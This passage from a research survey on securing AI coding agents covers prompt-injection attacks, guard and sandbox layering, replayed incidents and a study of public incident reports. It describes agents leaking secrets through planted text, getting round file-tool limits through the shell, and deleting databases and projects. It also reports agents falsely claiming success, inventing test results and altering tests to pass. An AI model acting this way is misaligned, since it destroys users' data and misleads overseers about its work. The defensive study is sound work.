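Random field names stopped the attacks on structured records about as well, and the models still answered 74 to 84 per cent of the harmless questions correctly. On web pages, where the random code replaced each button's number, every attack failed unless the attacker guessed the code. In the agent test, most of the attacks that still succeeded were on tasks that process a complete list, such as adding up payments, where the agent included a false entry.

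A harness can use ordinary code to read the author from the tracker's record and compare it with a list of maintainers, rather than relying on the model's reading. The code follows the record's exact format, so it does not mistake a comment's text for its author field.

### Replaying incidents with defences in place

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents offline. Each rebuild has a control version that lacks only the suspected cause. One rebuild recreates an incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database. The project's tests use the live database in the rebuild and a temporary one in the control. After each session, ordinary code checks the final state for damage. Across 108 rebuilds, five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the suspected cause and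 in at most 1 per cent without it.

Wang and colleagues also ran about half of the rebuilds with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For 25 of these 62, they wrote an adaptive variant designed to cause the same harm in a form the defence might miss. The table shows totals across the sessions of all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, adaptive variant |
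|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Limits on tools, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The two columns cover different sets of incidents, so the gaps between them only roughly measure what adaptation achieves. Still, tool limits lost far more of their effect than data-flow tracking did. Many of the limits checked the form of an action, such as a particular path, and the variants reached the same result another way.

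Whether an approval prevents harm can also depend on what it is tied to. In one rebuild, the publisher changes a tool after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in 0 of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the tool's description, which the harness checked at each call. Any change to the description invalidates the approval, so the check doesn't have to judge whether the new description is malicious. But it can't detect a tool that was harmful from the start, or one whose code changes while its description stays the same.

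The perfect result for confirmation depends on an ideal simulated user, who approved only actions requested in the task, never got tired and never believed a false explanation. Real users of the coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked would have had to recognise that the agent's own reasons were mistaken.

With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26 per cent), compared with 94 of 234 (40 per cent) without a defence. With data-flow tracking it completed 18 of 27 (67 per cent). The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without any defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 (78 per cent) with confirmation and 154 of 234 (66 per cent) without a defence. Confirmation is unlikely to have made the tasks easier, so the incidents tested with it were probably easier ones. GPT-5.6-luna's lower rate with confirmation could also be due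 to chance, because it comes from only 27 sessions.

ROGUE-AI also tests whether warnings reduce harm, which matters for outcome prediction. On the rebuilds where each model caused harm most often, Wang and colleagues followed every tool output with a note naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database. Harm then occurred in 1 of 40 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in at most 62 per cent of sessions with the other models. With a neutral note of the same length, it occurred in 83 to 98 per cent. Stating the consequence mattered, since harm still occurred in 58 to 82 per cent of sessions when the note gave only the fact without its consequence.

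As in the forecasting experiments, though, some agents went ahead anyway. In 42 of 208 harmful sessions, the model took the harmful step in at least four of five repeats, and a warning immediately before the step did not halve the harm. All but five of these 42 sessions came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### How an approved route can undo a sandbox

Singh and Srinivasa studied what happens when a developer combines defences. In their set-up, a guard checks each tool call before it runs, and a sandbox limits which files and networks the running tool can reach. The table shows their comparison of these two layers and adds the scanner, which they tested separately.

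| Action | Guard, before the call | Sandbox, during the call | Scanner, after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | The path the agent wrote | The file that the path leads to | The file's contents |
| Writing a file | The path the agent wrote | Whether the location is writable | The tool's confirmation |
| Sending a request | The service's name and the message | The network destination | The service's reply |
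| Running a shell command | The command's text | The folders and networks it tries to reach | The printed output |

Because of these differences, the guard and the sandbox can complement each other. When an agent tried to change a protected file using a different name for it, the guard approved the harmless-looking path, but the sandbox refused the write.

Sending data is harder to control because some legitimate tasks require it. In one task, the agent has to send a status report to an approved service. The sandbox has no network access, so the harness sends approved requests through a separate route. The guard's rule checks only the destination, so if a planted instruction makes the agent include a secret in the report, the guard approves the request and the harness delivers it.

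The main experiments used a small local model and attacks that did not adapt to the defences. The researchers ran every task twice with each combination.

| Defences | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmless tasks completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
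| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox with delivery route | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same with a check for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. The delivery route restored the uploads but also let through the leaks that the guard failed to stop. The check for secrets looked for complete lines from the project's secrets file. In the larger set, it failed twice, both times on the same task, because the agent sent only part of a line.

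A follow-up with two existing products, SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox, gave similar results. SafeAgents included a scanner that could pass suspicious calls to a judge model. Harm occurred in 4 of 8 attack runs with SafeAgents alone, 0 of 12 with OpenShell alone and 0 of 9 with both. With the delivery route added, harm occurred in 2 of 7 runs. These totals exclude 12 runs in which the judge ran out of output tokens before giving a verdict. A larger token limit would not have stopped the two leaks, because the scanner found nothing suspicious in those calls and never passed them to the judge.

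A stricter rule for the delivery route accepted only a few exact messages. In a small test, it blocked both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break differently. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed that it had published the report. A second version allowed differences in formatting, and it accepted both harmless uploads while still blocking both attacks. This works for one fixed public message, but defining acceptable content for free-form reports would be much harder.

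Researchers' measurements can miss the same attacks that the defences miss. In another 72 runs, the automatic check for leaks missed three encoded secrets. Two of these leaks occurred when the guard was the only defence. After Singh and Srinivasa decoded the messages, the number of harmful attack runs with the guard alone rose from 2 to 4 out of 6.

### A scanner that changed nothing in a banking test

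Singh and Srinivasa also tested the Prompt Guard scanner from LlamaFirewall, Meta's collection of agent defences, on three AgentDojo banking tasks. They ran each task twice with planted text and twice without it. The agent made unauthorised transfers in four of the six runs with planted text, both with and without the scanner. The scanner let through all 26 tool outputs it checked, including eight that contained planted text, so the agent's actions and answers were the same with and without it.

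The banking test gave only two distinct cases for judging the scanner. In two of the six injected samples, the agent never read the planted text, so the scanner wasn't tested. The other four were two tasks with identical repeats. The scanner missed both, which is compatible with a true miss rate as low as about 22 per cent. In Liu's much larger AgentDojo test, the same detector caught 69 per cent of attacks with a threshold set for that benchmark. The banking test also left out LlamaFirewall's other main component, AlignmentCheck, so it can't support a general verdict on LlamaFirewall.

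### When layers fail independently

Let m₁ be the share of attacks that the first layer misses, and let m₂ be the share of those missed attacks that the second layer also misses. The share that gets past both is

m₁ × m₂.

If the failures are unrelated, as assumed earlier for two scanners, m₂ equals the second layer's miss rate for all attacks. If both layers miss the same attacks, m₂ is 100 per cent and the second layer adds no protection.

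Two products from different companies can have the same weakness. Singh and Srinivasa gave 19 sets of files containing planted text to Prompt Guard 2 and to ProtectAI's detector. Both missed all 19, although both flagged three obvious attacks. Each detector read only the first 512 tokens of each set and may not have reached some of the planted text, but that limit is itself a weakness they share.

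Defences of different types can fail together if they rely on the same assumption. Prompt Guard 2, AlignmentCheck and IsolateGPT work differently, but none of them checks whether the agent has correctly understood who wrote a piece of data. Even if the three failed independently against false data, combining them would lower attack success only from 49 to about 38 per cent, because each stops few of these attacks. A person who approves an action based on the agent's explanation also relies on the same false data.

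A mistake in one layer can also carry over to another. The delivery route sent whatever the guard approved, without checking the message separately. In the SafeAgents test, the judge depended on the scanner in a similar way, because it never received calls that the scanner had cleared.

Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different information, apply different rules and can each block an action regardless of the other's result. The guard and sandbox met these conditions for the protected file. Scanning, trust tiers and outcome prediction could meet them too, because scanning examines an output's text, trust tiers use its origin and outcome prediction examines an action's effects. But trust tiers would depend on the scanner if the harness raised the tier of every text that the scanner passed. None of these tests combined all three designs.

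The formula describes an average over a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker can search for the few attacks that every layer misses and use only those. A developer should therefore run each layer separately on the same attacks, list the ones they all miss, and give that list to the attacker in later tests.

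## Incidents and the practice of deployed agents

Researchers choose the attacks and mistakes in their experiments, so the results don't show which problems are common in ordinary use. Reports from users provide some evidence. Zhong and colleagues, who built the staging system YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Planted instructions contributed to only 21. Far more often, the agent misunderstood the task, did more than the user had asked or used a command incorrectly.

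### How the researchers collected the reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, where users describe problems to a program's developers. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of security flaws. They cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

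Of the 290 reports, the researchers classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. They read 100 reports themselves to define categories for causes and damage. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. The main text doesn't report how often the agent's labels matched their own, so small differences between categories mean little.

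### Causes

The survey divides the causes among the model, the harness and the user. The model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and the user to 105. These numbers add up to more than 290 because a report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model takes a wrong action | 130 | The user asks for files to go into an archive, and the agent deletes them |
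| Model doesn't follow the user's instructions | 56 | The agent admits that it skipped checking the rules |
| Model follows planted instructions | 21 | A web page leads the agent to leak secrets |
| Guardrail fails | 147 | The file-reading tool refuses access, so the agent opens the file from the shell |
| Policy is too rigid for the task | 130 | Write access to the whole project lets the agent overwrite credentials |
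| User has switched on automatic approval | 80 | The agent runs every command without asking |
| Approval request is uninformative | 31 | The request names a script but doesn't show what it does |

Better models could reduce several of these problems, but not all. In 28 reports, the harness condensed a long session and dropped the user's instruction from the context. No model can follow an instruction it no longer receives, but a rule that the harness enforces would still apply.

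In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell, so the agent could bypass the restriction with a shell command. In 52, the harness filtered shell commands by their text, which doesn't reliably show their effects. Sandboxes contributed to the problem in 41 reports, partly because they were too strict. They blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, and users who kept getting requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox eventually turned it off. Sandboxes can also be too permissive, because an agent can still delete any project file it is allowed to change.

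Public reports contain mostly failures, because a user whose sandbox stops a harmful deletion has little reason to post about it. The harness's 75 per cent share of all reports therefore does not measure how often guardrails fail.

### Damage

Zhong and colleagues analysed the damage in the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding from each percentage the reports that lacked the relevant information. Agents overwrote files in 44 per cent of cases, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, the user's other files or secrets. Confining the agent to the project folder could have prevented much of this, but agents often need legitimate access to files outside it. For example, programs read settings from the user's home folder, and package managers install files in shared locations.

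The agent's own account is a poor guide to whether something went wrong. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In one of these, it erased a file and immediately reported that there had been no problems. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21 per cent of cases, and made false claims, such as presenting invented test results, in 11 per cent.

Most users (83 per cent) noticed the harm immediately, but 10 per cent noticed it later and 8 per cent never noticed it. Users permanently lost some or all of the affected data in 40 per cent of cases and needed considerable effort to recover it in another 29 per cent. In the remaining 31 per cent, recovery was easy, for example because Git still had the earlier version.

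Git offers only partial protection, however. It doesn't record files outside the project or those the developer has told it to ignore, which often include secrets and large data files. It also misses work the developer hasn't saved to its history. An agent can delete the history too, because it is stored in an ordinary folder.

### What public reports cannot show

The survey can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows what share of harmful sessions leads to a public report. The 158 incidents would represent about 16,000 harmful sessions if one in a hundred is reported, and about 1.6 million if one in ten thousand is. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of sessions, which the survey doesn't have.

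For the same reason, Claude Code's 97 reports and Codex's 61 don't show which is safer. A product gets more reports if it has more users, if they let it do more, or if its developers run a public issue tracker. Many of the reports also concern older models and versions.

The mix of damage is probably distorted as well. A deleted home folder makes a more memorable post than a file restored in a minute, so permanent losses may be overrepresented. Silent leaks are almost certainly underrepresented. In the survey, security researchers reported the cases that affected users didn't notice. Companies may miss them too. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop found that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not detect prompt injection or unauthorised agent actions.

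The figure of 21 may therefore understate the harm caused by planted instructions. The survey also covers only harm involving files, and reports about agents that handle email or payments could have a very different mix of causes.

### Four cases and the three defences

The survey describes each report in a sentence or two and usually omits what the agent had read beforehand, which often determines whether a trust rule would have applied.

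In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". It hadn't marked the name as literal, so the shell interpreted it as the user's home folder and deleted that instead. Scanning would not have helped, since the mistake was in the agent's own command. A low-water-mark rule would have refused the deletion only if the agent had already read something untrusted. Staging would have worked best, because the command would have run on pending copies and the list of changes would have shown a mass deletion outside the project before anything was final.

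In a second case, a Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Neither scanning nor trust tiers address this, because the user wanted the agent to delete files and no outsider was involved. A limit on the number of deletions could have stopped the agent early, unless the user had disabled that too. With staging, the user could have left the protection on, since the agent can remove duplicates in the pending copy without asking about each one. The user would then have made one decision at the end, when the loss of most of the project would have been hard to overlook.

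Settings files cause a different problem, because changing them can be part of the task. While installing a Model Context Protocol server, an agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it. The user lost the configurations and access tokens for all their servers. If the agent had first read a setup guide from the web, a low-water-mark rule would have blocked the initial change, but it would also have blocked a correct one, so the user would have had to approve the new settings separately. Staging would have preserved the original file in either case.

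In three reports, agents with write access to the project changed the editor's security settings. A fixed rule that bars agents from writing to those settings files seems safer than relying on a reviewer to notice one altered line.

In the fourth case, an attacker planted text on a web page that led an agent to leak secrets without the user noticing. A scanner could have stopped the attack when the agent fetched the page, if it had recognised the planted text. The integrity rules for files would have needed a further rule about secrets, such as blocking outgoing messages once the agent has read both private data and untrusted text. File staging would have shown no change, so the harness would have had to check either the outgoing message or the attempt to read the secret.

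Overwritten and deleted files make up 83 per cent of the cases in which the type of damage is known. A staging system like YoloFS could in principle have held back all of this damage, whereas scanning could have helped with at most the 21 reports that involve planted instructions. But the comparison favours staging, since the survey comes from a team that develops a staging system and looked only for file misuse. Staging also prevents harm only if someone recognises the damage in the list of changes. In several reports, agents altered a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program, which can look like ordinary work in such a list.

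### Guardrails in six coding agents

Zhong and colleagues also compared the protections in six widely used harnesses as of spring 2026. These products change quickly, so some entries may be out of date. The columns on file access cover each harness's own file tools, not shell commands. "On, with fallback" means the harness offers to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox.

| Harness | Writing inside the project | Access outside the project | Built-in rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
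|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

These policies depend on where a file is, not on who could have written its contents. In the running example, the notes file is inside the project, so under the policies in the table, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor would let their file tools add the planted line without asking the developer. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot would ask, but the developer would still have to recognise that the supposed release rule came from a stranger.

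Claude Code and OpenCode also let users set rules for particular paths, so a team could forbid changes to the notes file. But a shell command could still change the file unless the file system or kernel enforced the rule.

None of the protections in the comparison holds changes for later review. When the harness asks the user to approve a shell command, it shows the command but not its effects. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and Codex generated a multi-line script that handled errors and checked the result. It also offered to stop asking for approval of commands that begin with "sed -i". If the user accepted, Codex could use that command to edit any file in place without asking.

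Zhong and colleagues tested four of the products on the eleven tasks with hidden damage described earlier. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten tasks. Copilot also let it happen in ten, and in the remaining task it read the scripts, recognised the danger and asked the user. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked every time whether it could run the command outside its sandbox. Because these requests didn't mention the hidden effects, the researchers didn't count them as successful protection.

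Stricter limits can also make an agent ask more questions and complete fewer tasks. In the test with 112 simple file tasks, Gemini asked an average of 2.2 questions per task and completed 75 per cent, while Copilot asked 1.3 and completed 96 per cent. Most of Gemini's failures occurred because its policy blocked access outside the project. Codex asked no questions about files inside the project because its sandbox lets the agent change them freely. This interrupts the user less but also gives less protection against the most common kinds of damage in the survey.

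The survey doesn't examine whether these products scan tool outputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry association of AI developers, reports that developers use classifiers to flag attacks in a model's inputs, outputs and internal activations. Its examples are Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Google's protections for Gemini. Other developers mark untrusted text so the model can recognise it as outside data, or stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. Otherwise, an attacker could make an agent leak a secret by having it put the secret in a made-up address and open the link. The brief doesn't give error rates for any of these measures.

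### Workspace limits in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can work with models from many companies. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested it with six models on 47 attack scenarios. Without added protection, it resisted between 17 and 83 per cent of the attacks, depending on the model. It did worst against attempts to reach files outside its assigned folder, resisting only 17 per cent of them on average.

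This figure mainly reflects how rarely the models refused, not how strong a sandbox is, because the researchers logged shell commands that reached outside the folder in these baseline tests but didn't block them. Singh and Srinivasa's test of an enforced sandbox, by contrast, recorded no harm. Telling an agent to stay in a folder is therefore a weak protection, even though a boundary enforced by the operating system can work well.

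Shan and colleagues then added a layer that examines each tool call before it runs. It quickly approves commands on a list of safe operations, checks others against 35 patterns, uses a model to judge their purpose and refers high-risk ones to a person. With this layer, the share of attacks stopped ranged from 19 to 92 per cent across models. If the same model was weakest in both tests, the layer helped it stop only about one more of the 47 attacks. The safe list includes commands that only read files. Reading an access key can do harm even though reading most files does not, so approval must also depend on which file the command opens.

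Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, compared OpenClaw with five related products using 205 test cases. Attempts to gather information about the system and its network often succeeded in all six, with an average success rate above 65 per cent. These actions are hard to block because administrators do the same things for legitimate reasons.

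The software around the model also made a large difference. OpenClaw and KimiClaw, a service from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both ran on the model Kimi K2.5. Attempts to spread to other computers succeeded 8 per cent of the time with OpenClaw and 67 per cent with KimiClaw. These percentages fit one and eight successes in twelve tests of each, so the true difference could be considerably smaller, but chance does not easily explain it. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's more permissive software and its greater ability to carry out long series of steps.

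KimiClaw's web interface has a filter that blocks user messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the path of a system password file. The filter doesn't protect against indirect prompt injection, because text from a web page or an issue tracker reaches the agent through a tool, and the filter never checks that text. It also returns an error to users who ask legitimate questions about the password file.

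### Recommendations from industry and government

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) drew more than 80 substantive responses, including one from Anthropic. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are slowing their adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, common standards and help with sharing information.

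The Frontier Model Forum's brief largely agrees on general principles. It recommends established controls such as sandboxes, limited file access and limits on network traffic, and says that existing security frameworks were not designed for the problems specific to agents. Differences appear in the individual responses, which the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* summarises independently of NIST.

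One difference is how much to rely on detection. The Forum, the search company Perplexity and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike all told NIST that agents need at least one fixed control outside the model. In its own brief, the Forum repeats that detection alone is not enough, but adds that fixed controls alone may make agents less useful, so developers may want to add classifiers. The experiments described earlier support both points.

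Several companies, including ServiceNow and Docusign, want people to approve consequential actions. Docusign gives the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. The Forum also recommends confirmation before irreversible actions, but warns that users may click through the requests, leaving only an illusion of oversight. The survey's reports of automatic approval and uninformative requests support this concern.

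The responses also differ from the brief on undoing damage. The Technology Policy Institute lists monitoring with rollback among the most frequent requests to NIST. Elastic, for example, proposes a system that isolates a suspicious agent and reverses its actions before the damage spreads. The Forum mentions reversibility only as part of a possible future, and its brief doesn't discuss staging or forecasts of an action's effects. The omission is surprising because the Forum says its measures may also help against accidents, and many accidents with files would be easy to undo if the harness kept the originals.

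The brief and the institute's summary both discuss recording where data came from, but neither describes trust tiers for files. The Forum presents CaMeL as a way to track the origin of values. The internet company Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, propose cryptographic proof of origin in their responses to NIST. A signature could help a harness label files after a copy or download has removed other records. But it proves only who signed the file, not whether the agent should follow its contents.

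The Forum also suggests restricting combinations of abilities. An attacker can steal data most easily when an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send messages to the outside. Removing any one of these abilities makes the theft much harder, and a developer can do this without labelling every file. But the coding agent in the running example has all three, and it would be much less useful without the project's access keys, the public tracker or the network.

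Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommends virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the host computer's kernel and a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. The sandboxes in the survey's comparison use Bubblewrap, Landlock or Docker, which on Linux all rely on the host's kernel. These sandboxes can still prevent most accidental damage, but they protect less well against a program written to break out. ACT, an association of app developers, warns NIST against requirements that only very large companies could meet. That concern could apply to defences that call another model before every action.

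Better incident records would help settle some of these questions. Microsoft, like Anthropic, told NIST that the US government's definitions of a security incident don't fit harm caused by an authorised agent. Others proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the existing one for ordinary software. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop also called for common reporting formats and better preservation of evidence, because the same agent may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. But to calculate how often agents cause harm, researchers would also need the companies to publish how many sessions their agents run.
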